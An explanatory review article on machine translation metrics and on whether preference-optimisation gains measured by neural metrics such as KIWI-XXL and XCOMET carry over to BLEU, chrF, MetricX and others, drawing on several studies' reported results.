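# Do gains on one translation metric carry over to others? Metric agreement after preference optimisation and other metric-driven training

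## How translations are scored and how a score becomes a training signal

A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, so researchers can't evaluate a machine translation system by checking its output against a single right answer. Human judges are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that estimate a translation's quality as a number by comparing it with the source sentence, a human reference translation or both.

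Metrics began as a way to compare finished systems. Over the past decade, and especially since large language models (LLMs) entered translation research, developers have also used them to train systems. They use metric scores to select training data, to choose which of two translations a model should prefer, or as a reward. A model trained this way usually scores higher on the metric used in training. Whether it also scores higher on other metrics and with human readers depends partly on how the metrics work and how closely they are related.

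### Lexical metrics: BLEU and chrF

Lexical metrics compare the wording of a translation with the wording of a reference. The oldest in common use is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU* (2002) on the premise that a translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one. BLEU counts n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the number of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference, divided by the number of n-grams in the output. A word counts as a match only as often as the reference contains it. Without that cap, an output consisting of "the" seven times over would get a perfect word precision against "The cat is on the mat". With the cap it gets 2/7. The full formula is

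BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, stops a system from scoring well by outputting only a few safe words. It equals 1 when the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the output length and r is the reference length. The counts are totals for the whole test set, not for individual sentences. A score of 1, which papers usually print as 100, requires output identical to a reference, and even good human translators fall far short. In the original experiments, one scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four.

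Maja Popović proposed chrF in 2015. It works on runs of characters, normally up to six, and combines precision P (the share of the output's character runs that the reference contains) with recall R (the share of the reference's runs that the output contains):

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With the usual β = 2, chrF gives recall more weight than precision. A word with the wrong ending still shares most of its characters with the right one, so chrF penalises wrong endings in inflected languages less than BLEU does.

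Neither formula measures meaning. Papineni and colleagues noted that a system writing "East Asian economy" is penalised heavily if all the references read "economy of East Asia". They expected such accidents to cancel out over a large test set, since every system is scored against the same references. That is reasonable if systems differ from the references at random, but less safe if training has steadily pushed a system towards different phrasing.

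### Neural metrics: COMET-22, KIWI, XCOMET, BLEURT and MetricX

A neural metric is a language model trained to predict human ratings. Most of the ratings come from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions and collects judgements of the entries. In direct assessment (DA), an annotator gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark individual errors and grade their severity. DA ratings are noisy, and MQM annotations are more reliable but much scarcer.

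The best-known family of neural metrics began with Rei, Stewart and colleagues' *COMET* (2020). *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes its structure. A multilingual encoder turns the source, the translation and the reference into vectors, a pooling step condenses these into one vector per text, and a small network computes a score from the results. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predicted scores close to human scores.

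*COMET-22* (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022) presents the 2022 version of COMET, a WMT entry that combines two models. The first was trained on DA ratings from 2017 to 2020, and the second also learned from MQM annotations to tag each word as correct or wrong. Most papers that report COMET-22 instead run a single public checkpoint, wmt22-comet-da.

Leaving the reference out of the input turns such a model into a quality estimation (QE) metric. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) introduced one with about 550 million parameters, called KIWI-22 here. Its 2023 successor, KIWI-XXL, has about ten billion. Researchers use the name "CometKiwi" for either model, although their scores fall in different ranges.

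*xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) added error detection. It predicts a severity for each word of the translation and computes a penalty e from the errors, with 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. The penalty becomes a score of (25 − e)/25, with a floor at zero, so a translation with one major and two minor errors gets 18/25, or 0.72. The final score is a weighted sum of this score and three direct predictions, made from the source, from the reference and from both together. The source-based parts work without a reference, so the same checkpoint can serve as a reference-based metric or a QE metric, and the two modes give different scores.

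BLEURT and MetricX are Google metrics outside the COMET family. BLEURT compares the translation with the reference without using the source. The 2023 version of MetricX, by Juraska and colleagues, is a fine-tuned mT5 language model that predicts an error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better.

| Metric | Kind | Compares the translation with | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | lexical | reference | higher |
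| COMET-22 | neural | source and reference | higher |
| KIWI-22, KIWI-XXL | neural, QE | source | higher |
| XCOMET | neural, with or without reference | source, reference or both | higher |
| BLEURT | neural | reference | higher |
| MetricX | neural | reference (source in its QE version) | lower |

Many of the neural metrics share developers, architecture or training data. Overlapping teams at Unbabel and the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon made COMET-22, both KIWI models and XCOMET. XCOMET has the same architecture as the scaled-up KIWI models and was trained largely on WMT ratings, first about a million DA samples (including data from 2017 to 2020) and then 176,000 MQM samples. BLEURT and MetricX have other architectures but also learned from WMT ratings. When KIWI-XXL and XCOMET scores rise together, the two gains are therefore far from independent. This overlap is one source of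 metric interference, the distortion that arises when the evaluating metric or a related one also shaped the outputs.

Researchers accept this because neural metrics agree with human raters more often than BLEU and chrF do. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) measured how often each metric ranked two systems in the same order as human raters, using 6,530 pairs of systems from a Microsoft collection called ToShip23. KIWI-22 agreed with the raters on 81.5% of the pairs, XCOMET on 81.4%, COMET-22 on 78.6%, chrF on 71.9% and BLEU on 70.3%. Random guessing would give 50%.

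### Four routes from metric to model

The simplest way to use a metric in development is to filter training data. Developers score a large collection of sentence pairs, usually with a QE metric, remove those with low scores and train on the rest.

A metric can also select among a trained model's outputs without changing the model's weights. In N-best reranking, the model produces several translations of a sentence and the system outputs the one that a QE metric scores highest. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a reference-based metric instead, with the model's own samples standing in for the missing reference. The model samples, say, 50 translations, and the metric scores each one against each of the other 49. The system outputs the translation with the highest average score, which is the one most similar to the other samples according to that metric. This takes 2,450 metric calls for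 one sentence, so developers sometimes run MBR decoding once over a training set and fine-tune a model on the selected translations.

Reinforcement learning uses the score directly as a reward. The model translates a text, the metric scores the translation, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces this practice back to the mid-2010s, when the rewards were lexical metrics and models learned to produce disfluent text full of words that matched the reference. Metrics that measure meaning reduced the problem. Gehrmann argues that evaluation metrics are nearly the same thing as reward models, the networks that score an LLM's answers during training. In his own test on hard pairs of translations, KIWI-22 picked the one that humans preferred in 86% of English-to-Chinese cases, compared with 80% for the much larger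 GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, KIWI-22 did so in 59% of cases and GPT-4o in 77%. A metric's quality as a reward evidently varies with the language direction.

The last way to turn scores into a training signal is to build preference pairs, each made of two translations of one source, with one marked chosen and the other rejected. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) set the pattern in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They took about 2,000 sentences for each of five language pairs and collected three translations of every sentence in both directions. These were the human reference, GPT-4's translation and one from ALMA-13B-LoRA, the 13-billion-parameter translation model they wanted to improve. They scored all three with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, both used without a reference. They marked the translation with the highest average score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, and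 discarded the middle one. Since all three candidates are strong, the rejected translation is often good too.

In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) tried this method and another that needs no outside systems. In the second, the base model produces 50 translations of each sentence and a metric ranks them. Each pair has a chosen translation ranked at or above the model's ordinary output and a rejected one ranked at or below it.

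A preference pair records which of two translations scored higher but not by how much, so a margin of a tenth of a point counts as much as one of ten points. The order is also less reliable than the system-level figures above suggest. Metrics are good at ranking systems because errors on single sentences average out over a test set, but a preference pair compares translations of a single sentence. Rei and colleagues measured sentence-level agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Average agreement with MQM ratings across three language directions was 0.33 for COMET-22, 0.30 for the same team's QE entry and 0.10 for BLEU. A preference dataset therefore contains many pairs that a professional translator would have labelled the other way round or called a tie.

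### The SFT, DPO and CPO losses

Once the data exist, training needs a loss, a number that shrinks as the model does more of what the developer wants. Let P(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to a translation y of the current source sentence. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the chosen translation:

SFT loss = −log P(chosen)

The loss falls as that translation becomes more probable. The rejected translation plays no part, and the model receives no warning about near misses.

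Direct preference optimisation (DPO) brings in the rejected translation and a reference model P₀, which is a frozen copy of the model from before the preference training and has nothing to do with reference translations:

DPO loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(chosen) / P₀(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)) ] )

The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more probable the chosen translation has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected one. Their difference is the margin by which training has moved the model towards the chosen translation. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off as the margin grows. Xu et al. and Gisserot-Boukhlef et al. both set β to 0.1.

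Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) removes the reference model and adds the SFT loss:

CPO loss = −log σ( β × [ log P(chosen) − log P(rejected) ] ) − log P(chosen)

Running one model instead of two saves memory and time. Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical justification for using one model. They show that if the reference model were ideal and always produced the chosen translation, the first term of the CPO loss would be an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant, so reducing that term would also limit the DPO loss. The proof depends on this ideal reference model, whereas DPO in practice uses an ordinary earlier checkpoint. The SFT term comes from a constraint that keeps the model close to the chosen translations.

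An example with invented numbers shows what each part of the loss does. At the start of training, the model gives the chosen translation a log-probability of −12 and the rejected one −10, so it rates the rejected translation as more likely. The margin is −2, and multiplying by β = 0.1 gives −0.2. Since σ(−0.2) is 0.450, the preference term is −log 0.450 = 0.798. Adding the SFT term of 12 gives a CPO loss of 12.798. The other rows of the table show possible results of further training.

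| State of the model | log P(chosen) | log P(rejected) | Preference term | SFT term | CPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −12 | −10 | 0.798 | 12 | 12.798 |
| Both translations more probable | −10 | −8 | 0.798 | 10 | 10.798 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −10 | −14 | 0.513 | 10 | 10.513 |
| Both less probable | −13 | −20 | 0.403 | 13 | 13.403 |

Plain SFT gives the second and third rows the same loss, because the chosen translation is equally probable in both. Two translations of one sentence share many words, so raising the probability of one tends to raise that of the other, and only the preference term favours the model that has learned to separate them. The last row shows why the SFT term is needed. There the probability of the good translation has fallen, but that of the bad one has fallen further. This lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.341 but raises the CPO loss. The balance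 between the terms depends on the implementation. As written here, the SFT term grows with sentence length, and averaging it over words or word pieces instead gives the preference term more weight.

### Carry-over

The optimised metric is the one used to select data, rank candidates, give rewards or pick outputs. A held-out metric is used only to evaluate the result. Carry-over means that a gain on the optimised metric comes with a gain on a held-out one.

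Suppose a developer trains a translation model on preference pairs built with KIWI-XXL. If every metric improves, including BLEU and chrF, the natural explanation is that the translations are better, though a bias common to all the metrics could produce the same pattern. If XCOMET and KIWI-22, which belong to the same family as KIWI-XXL, improve while BLEURT and MetricX barely move, the metrics outside the family may be less sensitive, or the model's output may have gained features that raise scores only within that family. The most disputed case is when neural metrics improve but others, typically BLEU and chrF, get worse, as Xu and colleagues found in translation out of English. Results often differ between translation into and out of English, and an average over both can hide a fall in one of them.

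Carry-over is also a matter of degree. A held-out metric may rise by too little for anyone to notice a difference in the translations.

### What a score difference is worth

One point of BLEU and one point of COMET-22 are very different amounts, and rescaling does not help, because the metrics differ in reliability as well as in range. Kocmi and colleagues translate score differences into expected agreement with human raters instead. They sorted the system pairs in ToShip23 by score difference, took the 300 pairs nearest to each level, and counted how often humans ranked the two systems as the metric did. Through these points they drew a curve:

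estimated agreement = a / (1 + e^(−b × difference))

The constant a is the ceiling that a metric approaches as the difference grows, and b is how fast it approaches. The table gives the differences that correspond to three levels of agreement, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Xu and colleagues added the KIWI-XXL row to the original list.

| Metric | 60% agreement | 80% agreement | 90% agreement |
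|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 2.34 | never |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.33 | 1.07 | 1.73 |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| KIWI-22 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| XCOMET | 0.37 | 1.24 | 1.99 |
| KIWI-XXL | 0.39 | 1.24 | 2.08 |

Xu and colleagues use 80% as their threshold for a convincing improvement, which requires a gain of at least 1.24 points on KIWI-XXL and XCOMET and 0.53 on KIWI-22. This is more informative than a significance test alone, which shows how easily chance could produce a difference. With a large enough test set, a difference too small for any reader to notice will be statistically significant.

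The thresholds in the table are rough, especially for preference-tuned LLMs. Almost none of the systems in ToShip23 were LLMs. The figures are also averages over all languages, although chrF behaves differently for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The relation between the two systems matters even more. A gain of 2 BLEU points meant about 90% agreement when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% when different teams had built them. A preference-tuned model is a version of the original model, which puts the pair in the first group. But if tuning changes the model's wording a great deal, the comparison may behave more like one in the second group, and the data don't show which applies.

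A further assumption is that neither system was tuned to the metric. Kocmi and colleagues advise caution when evaluating with a metric that was also used in training. The 1.24-point threshold is therefore least reliable on KIWI-XXL when a model was trained on KIWI-XXL pairs.

### Why scores from different papers do not mix

BLEU scores depend on settings such as how the scoring program splits text into words. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between common configurations and introduced sacreBLEU, a tool that fixes the settings and prints a signature recording them. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) found that researchers were still copying BLEU scores from earlier papers without knowing how those scores had been computed.

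Neural metric scores also depend on the software and settings used to compute them, though this is less visible. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, scored one system's English-to-German output with the same COMET-22 checkpoint under two versions of the software and got 0.796 and 0.837. The package update therefore caused a gap of 4.1 on the 100-point scale, about seven times the threshold for 80% agreement. For English to Chinese, the newer version gave the lower score. Running the metric at 8-bit precision to save time inflated the English-to-Chinese score from 0.842 to 0.881 and cut the metric's agreement with humans on system rankings from 93% to 61%. At least 50 of the 417 papers they checked did not specify which COMET model was used.

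COMET-22 also penalises some kinds of broken output too lightly. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced a system's Russian translations with Ukrainian ones, its score dropped only from 0.853 to 0.797, and a file of empty lines still scored 0.3 to 0.4. A lexical metric would have exposed both problems, which is a practical reason to keep reporting BLEU or chrF, even for those who doubt them as measures of quality. Score levels also differ between language directions, partly because the human ratings behind them differ, so one unusual direction can distort an average over ten.

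A gain in a metric score is meaningful only against a baseline that the same team translated and scored in the same way, because reported scores for the same model can vary between papers. Xu and colleagues report that ALMA-13B-LoRA, before any preference training, averages 82.66 on KIWI-XXL for out-of-English translation, while Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report 81.17. This gap of 1.49 points is larger than the 1.24 that would count as a convincing improvement. The second team used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word piece. Differences in decoding, test set composition or averaging could each explain the gap.

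## What happens to the other metrics when a model is tuned to one

Developers tuned translation systems to metrics long before LLMs existed. A statistical system of the early 2000s ranked possible translations by a weighted sum of features, such as how common a phrase was in the target language. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) proposed choosing the weights that gave the best score on the evaluation metric itself, and systems tuned to a metric tended to do best on that metric. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Macherey, Och and colleagues, 2008) describes how the procedure calculates exactly how the errors in a fixed set of candidate translations change with each feature's weight, combines the results for all sentences, and picks the weight with the fewest errors. The usual metrics of that period were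 lexical, meaning they matched words, so a system tuned on one was evaluated on others much like it. Preference training usually optimises a neural metric, which makes BLEU and chrF held-out metrics of a quite different kind.

### ALMA-13B before and after CPO

The conflict between the two kinds of metric appeared in the first test of CPO. Xu and colleagues trained ALMA-13B-LoRA on pairs selected by the average of KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, and called the result ALMA-13B-R. Training took only one pass over the data and updated only 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model's size. The test sentences came from WMT and covered translation between English and Czech, German, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. The table gives averages over these five languages.

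| Metric | Out of English: before | After | Change | Into English: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIWI-XXL (optimised) | 82.66 | 85.74 | +3.08 | 81.50 | 82.43 | +0.93 |
| XCOMET (optimised) | 92.76 | 94.05 | +1.29 | 86.74 | 89.11 | +2.37 |
| KIWI-22 | 82.48 | 83.34 | +0.86 | 80.53 | 81.33 | +0.80 |
| COMET-22 | 87.00 | 87.74 | +0.74 | 84.59 | 85.21 | +0.62 |
| BLEURT | 75.02 | 76.04 | +1.02 | 73.96 | 74.79 | +0.83 |
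| BLEU | 31.87 | 27.03 | −4.84 | 35.82 | 35.45 | −0.37 |

In translation from English, all five neural metrics rose while BLEU fell by 15%. BLEU fell in each of the five target languages, by between 3.75 points (German) and 6.06 (Czech), and KIWI-XXL rose in each, by between 2.37 and 4.36. The same training had a similar effect on the smaller ALMA-7B, where KIWI-XXL rose from 80.80 to 83.34 and COMET-22 from 86.37 to 87.04, while BLEU fell from 29.78 to 25.41.

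These changes are large by Kocmi and colleagues' estimates of how often metrics agree with human raters. A BLEU difference of 2.34 normally means 80% agreement, so a loss of 4.84 suggests that raters would prefer the old model. A KIWI-XXL difference of 2.08 normally means 90% agreement, so a gain of 3.08 suggests that they would prefer the new one. At least one of the two estimates must be wrong for this pair of models. The change in the held-out COMET-22 also exceeds its 80% threshold of 0.56, and the change in BLEURT is just below its 80% threshold of 1.07.

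In translation into English, BLEU barely changed on average. It fell in four of the five languages, most of all in Chinese (by 2.23 points), but a gain of about 2.7 points in Icelandic, the only one of the five with little training data, offset more than half of these losses. Without Icelandic, the average drop is 1.15 points, still far smaller than the drop in translation out of English. The held-out neural metrics rose by similar amounts in both directions, so the size of the BLEU loss does not follow from the size of the neural gain.

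Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model had merely learned the biases of the metrics used to choose its training data. They rebuilt the preference pairs with KIWI-XXL alone and with XCOMET alone, and repeated the training each time. For translation out of English, the KIWI-XXL score still rose to 85.43 with XCOMET pairs, compared with 85.87 with KIWI-XXL pairs. The XCOMET score rose to 93.97 with KIWI-XXL pairs, compared with 94.09 with XCOMET pairs. A metric not used to choose the pairs thus showed 86% to 91% of the gain it showed when it was used. Into English, the share was 76% to 86%.

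Such strong carry-over is not very surprising between two metrics so closely related. BLEURT is a better check because it is outside the COMET family, although it was also trained on WMT ratings. It rose in all ten translation directions, by 0.21 to 2.11 points. Xu and colleagues repeated their evaluation on the WMT23 test set and found that KIWI-22, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET all rose again, but they did not report BLEU scores for it.

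### SFT and CPO with the same chosen translations

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran a controlled version of this experiment. They kept the same base model, source sentences, training settings and three candidate systems, but varied the metric used to pick the pairs (XCOMET, KIWI-XXL or chrF) and the loss (CPO or plain SFT on the chosen translations). As in the original recipe, XCOMET scored translations without a reference. For a given metric, SFT and CPO train towards the same chosen translations, so any difference between their results comes from the preference term and the rejected translations it uses.

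The main test set was WMT22, with 17,471 sentence pairs in the same ten directions. Besides the three metrics that were optimised in turn, they report MetricX and BLEU, which were not used to choose any preference pairs. These are the averages for translation out of English. Lower is better for MetricX and higher is better for the rest.

| Training, out of English | XCOMET | KIWI-XXL | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
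|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.91 | 81.17 | 1.83 | 49.49 | 28.28 |
| SFT, XCOMET pairs | 92.38 | 81.67 | 1.77 | 50.28 | 28.91 |
| CPO, XCOMET pairs | 92.75 | 83.60 | 1.64 | 47.69 | 25.63 |
| SFT, KIWI-XXL pairs | 92.44 | 81.93 | 1.77 | 50.49 | 29.03 |
| CPO, KIWI-XXL pairs | 92.19 | 83.64 | 1.71 | 48.11 | 25.35 |
| SFT, chrF pairs | 92.20 | 81.70 | 1.77 | 50.30 | 28.91 |
| CPO, chrF pairs | 88.89 | 80.99 | 1.84 | 42.50 | 19.33 |

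With XCOMET pairs, CPO lowered chrF from 49.49 to 47.69, whereas SFT raised it to 50.28. BLEU also fell under CPO and rose under SFT. Both methods improved all three neural metrics, and CPO improved them more. The error score from MetricX, which is outside the COMET family, fell by 0.19 under CPO and 0.06 under SFT. In these results, CPO's gains therefore carried over to a neural metric outside the COMET family but not to the lexical metrics.

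SFT with neural pairs improved the optimised metric and every other metric in the table, but the gains were small. XCOMET and KIWI-XXL rose by 0.47 to 0.76 points, well short of the 1.24 that Xu and colleagues treat as convincing, and chrF rose by at most 1.00, short of its threshold of 1.63. CPO raised KIWI-XXL much more, by about 2.4 points, but lowered chrF by 1.4 to 1.8 points.

Under CPO, gains carried over more fully from XCOMET to KIWI-XXL than the reverse. Training on XCOMET pairs raised KIWI-XXL by 2.43 points, almost exactly as much as training on KIWI-XXL pairs did. Training on KIWI-XXL pairs raised XCOMET by only 0.28 points, a third of the 0.84 achieved with XCOMET pairs. That 0.28 is an average that includes falls of 0.59 points for Czech and 1.00 for Icelandic. Xu and colleagues found nearly complete carry-over in both directions with a very similar set-up, so the exact proportions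 probably depend on details of the training and evaluation.

Translation into English shows no such conflict when a neural metric picks the pairs:

| Training, into English | XCOMET | KIWI-XXL | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.80 | 80.86 | 2.42 | 58.53 | 31.78 |
| SFT, XCOMET pairs | 89.13 | 81.49 | 2.37 | 59.82 | 32.92 |
| CPO, XCOMET pairs | 89.95 | 81.89 | 2.27 | 59.83 | 32.41 |
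| SFT, KIWI-XXL pairs | 89.26 | 81.70 | 2.34 | 60.01 | 33.06 |
| CPO, KIWI-XXL pairs | 89.82 | 82.04 | 2.24 | 60.22 | 32.58 |
| SFT, chrF pairs | 87.61 | 80.82 | 2.44 | 56.97 | 30.56 |
| CPO, chrF pairs | 78.51 | 75.62 | 2.83 | 45.32 | 19.41 |

Here CPO raised BLEU by 0.6 to 0.8 points, while Xu and colleagues saw it fall by 0.37. Both changes are so small that their direction may mean little. The untrained model's BLEU score for translation out of English is 31.87 in one study and 28.28 in the other, so only the changes in BLEU can be compared across the studies, not the scores themselves.

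The same pattern appeared on WMT23, which covers seven directions and leaves out Icelandic. Out of English, CPO with XCOMET pairs lowered chrF from 47.31 to 44.29 and BLEU from 29.43 to 25.15, while SFT on the same chosen translations raised them to 48.38 and 30.39. KIWI-XXL rose from 73.08 to 76.75 under CPO and to 73.99 under SFT, and MetricX improved from 2.42 to 2.09 under CPO and to 2.30 under SFT. Under CPO, the neural and lexical metrics diverged more than on WMT22, with a larger gain on KIWI-XXL and a larger drop in chrF. Into English, all five metrics again improved under both CPO and SFT.

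### When the optimised metric is lexical

CPO lowered chrF even when chrF was the metric being optimised. The last row of each table shows chrF falling by 7 points out of English and by 13 into English. On WMT22 every other average also got worse, although the out-of-English changes on KIWI-XXL and MetricX are tiny.

The collapse came from how the preference pairs were built. The human reference was one of the three candidates, and because it gets a perfect chrF score against itself, it was always the chosen translation. The rejected one was whichever of the two machine translations overlapped with it less. A model can widen the margin on such pairs by learning anything that distinguishes human text from machine text, which need not bring its translations of new sentences closer to the reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute the damage to the references, and chrF did rise once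 they removed them from the candidates. The collapse is therefore evidence about this way of building pairs and does not show that lexical metrics are poor training signals in general.

Plain SFT on the same references had little effect, good or bad. Out of English, it raised chrF to 50.30, slightly less than SFT on translations selected with KIWI-XXL. Into English, it lowered chrF by 1.56 points, while SFT with neural pairs raised it by 1.29 to 1.48. Even a developer who cared only about chrF would therefore have done better to select training translations with a neural metric.

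On WMT23, CPO with chrF pairs gave more mixed results. Into English, all five metrics again got worse. Out of English, chrF dropped from 47.31 to 37.96, BLEU from 29.43 to 18.13 and XCOMET from 86.19 to 83.21, but KIWI-XXL rose from 73.08 to 74.76 and MetricX improved from 2.42 to 2.34. The divergence was largest for Czech, where XCOMET fell by more than 8 points while KIWI-XXL rose by 0.75. Out of English, the model lost more than a third of its BLEU score and got clearly worse on XCOMET, the metric most closely related to KIWI-XXL of those used, yet its average KIWI-XXL gain of 1.68 would by itself pass the usual threshold for a convincing improvement. Neural metrics do not always move together, and agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it may seem.

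BLEU also worked poorly for choosing preference pairs in a later experiment. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes a method that trains on preference pairs drawn from translations made with and without the surrounding text. The method normally ranks candidates by the average of a sentence-level and a document-level COMET score. Using only one of the two scores made a negligible difference, but ranking by BLEU noticeably lowered performance. However, the main evaluation also relies on COMET-style metrics, which gave models trained on COMET-ranked pairs an advantage.

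### A neural gain that BLEU shared

Optimising a neural metric does not always lower BLEU for translation out of English, even when the training uses rejected translations. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024) started from a conventional 500-million-parameter NVIDIA model that translates English into 30 languages. Their method, Direct Quality Optimization, is DPO in repeated rounds with KIWI-22 as the judge.

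Each round begins with 8,000 English source segments. The model translates each one into Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian or Spanish, producing 64 sampled translations and its ordinary output. Each preference pair consists of the translation with the highest KIWI-22 score, which is the chosen one, and a rejected one picked at random from those that score more than 0.005 lower, a margin meant to exclude differences that are only noise. After eight passes of DPO over these pairs, the updated model translates a fresh set of segments for the next round. There are five rounds, so the pairs continue to reflect the model's current output as it changes.

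The table gives averages over all 30 languages, with the neural scores on a scale of 0 to 100. FLORES+ and NTREX are multilingual test sets.

| Metric | FLORES+: before | After | NTREX: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIWI-22 (optimised) | 83.87 | 85.08 | 80.99 | 82.55 |
| COMET-22 | 87.41 | 88.73 | 83.59 | 85.25 |
| BLEURT | 76.14 | 77.90 | 70.16 | 72.12 |
| BLEU | 34.19 | 35.31 | 30.31 | 31.21 |

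The gain on COMET-22 was as large as the gain on KIWI-22 itself, and on FLORES+ all three neural metrics rose by more than the difference that normally means 90% agreement with human raters. BLEU also rose, by 1.12 and 0.90 points on the two test sets, but these gains are less decisive. It increased in every language except Hindi, where it fell by 0.4 on both test sets although the neural metrics improved.

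BLEU on FLORES+ rose by 1.17 points in the 25 languages that never appeared in the preference data and by 0.84 in the five that did. The drop in Hindi alone explains almost all of this difference on FLORES+ and a little over half of the difference on NTREX, so the smaller gain in the five training languages is not clear evidence of the conflict seen in ALMA, with BLEU suffering where the optimisation was most direct.

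Uhlig and colleagues noticed a change that may partly explain the rise in BLEU. Latvian spells foreign names by sound and gives them case endings. The original model did this only occasionally, but the tuned model did it almost every time, turning "Louis Jourdain" into "Luiss Džordēns", for example. A Latvian reference would normally contain the adapted form, so adapting names correctly can raise BLEU as well as any metric that measures meaning. Professional translators also found fewer errors after the training. Across 100 segments per language, the weighted error score per segment fell from 6.26 to 5.22 for Japanese and from 6.40 to 5.03 for Lithuanian, though neither language was in the preference data.

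This study differs from the ALMA experiments in its model, loss and optimised metric, and in taking all its candidates from the model itself. It can't show which of these differences kept BLEU from falling.

### Newer models

The ALMA models were built on Llama 2, released in 2023. *CLewR* (Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu, 2026) repeats preference training on several later models. The paper mainly studies the order in which a model sees its training pairs, but it also reports results for each method without special ordering, and these serve as a replication. The pairs came from X-ALMA, a multilingual successor to ALMA, and the scores are averages over three training runs.

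The closest match to the earlier experiments is GemmaX2-9B, a model that its developers had already adapted to translation. The team tested it on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese with CPO and two related losses, ARPO and DPOP. ARPO is a version of CPO that weakens the penalty on the rejected translation when the model assigns the two translations similar probabilities. DPOP is a version of DPO that adds a penalty if the chosen translation becomes less probable.

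| Training of GemmaX2-9B | BLEU, out of English | COMET-22, out of English | BLEU, into English | COMET-22, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.27 | 88.85 | 41.06 | 88.87 |
| CPO | 36.36 | 89.04 | 41.00 | 89.05 |
| ARPO | 38.50 | 89.14 | 40.45 | 89.06 |
| DPOP | 38.23 | 89.01 | 41.93 | 89.09 |

CPO had the same effect as in ALMA, only weaker. Out of English, COMET-22 rose while BLEU fell by 0.91 points, less than a fifth of the loss in ALMA-13B. Into English, BLEU hardly changed. ARPO and DPOP raised both metrics out of English, although ARPO lowered BLEU by 0.61 points into English. None of the COMET-22 gains is larger than 0.29, about half the size that counts as convincing, so the newer model had little to gain on this metric from any of the three methods. The test was also narrow, covering only three closely related languages.

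Dragomir and colleagues saw much larger gains in general-purpose models, but these are weak evidence about whether gains carry over between metrics. When Gemma2-9B translated from English into six Romance languages, CPO raised its BLEU score from 19.85 to 33.53 and its COMET-22 score from 61.92 to 87.43. The low starting scores suggest that the model often failed to produce a clean translation at all, and any training that teaches it to do so will raise every metric. CPO did not always fix this problem, as Llama3.1-8B stayed below 2 BLEU from English after CPO but reached 33.50 with ARPO.

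For the same model, two lexical metrics, BLEU and chrF, moved in opposite directions. When Gemma2-9B was trained with CPO, BLEU into English rose from 34.98 to 36.44, while chrF fell from 65.66 to 63.04. The number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference improved, falling from 61 to 51 per 100 reference words. One possible reason is that the untrained model surrounded its translations with extra text. chrF favours recall, so it penalises additions less than BLEU and the edit count do. Whether a study finds that lexical quality fell can therefore depend on which lexical metrics it reports.

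### Which metrics rose and fell

The table below lists the direction of each change in average score, regardless of size. In the rows for Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, "all five" means XCOMET, KIWI-XXL, MetricX, chrF and BLEU, and the results apply to both WMT22 and WMT23 unless the row gives a year.

| Study and model | Loss and source of pairs | Direction | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
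| Xu and colleagues, ALMA-13B | CPO, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET | out of English | KIWI-XXL, XCOMET, KIWI-22, COMET-22, BLEURT | BLEU |
| | | into English | the same five | BLEU, slightly |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, ALMA-13B | SFT, XCOMET or KIWI-XXL | both | all five | none |
| | CPO, XCOMET or KIWI-XXL | out of English | XCOMET, KIWI-XXL, MetricX | chrF, BLEU |
| | | into English | all five | none |
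| | SFT, chrF | out of English | all five | none |
| | | into English | none | all five |
| | CPO, chrF | out of English, WMT22 | none | all five |
| | | out of English, WMT23 | KIWI-XXL, MetricX | XCOMET, chrF, BLEU |
| | | into English | none | all five |
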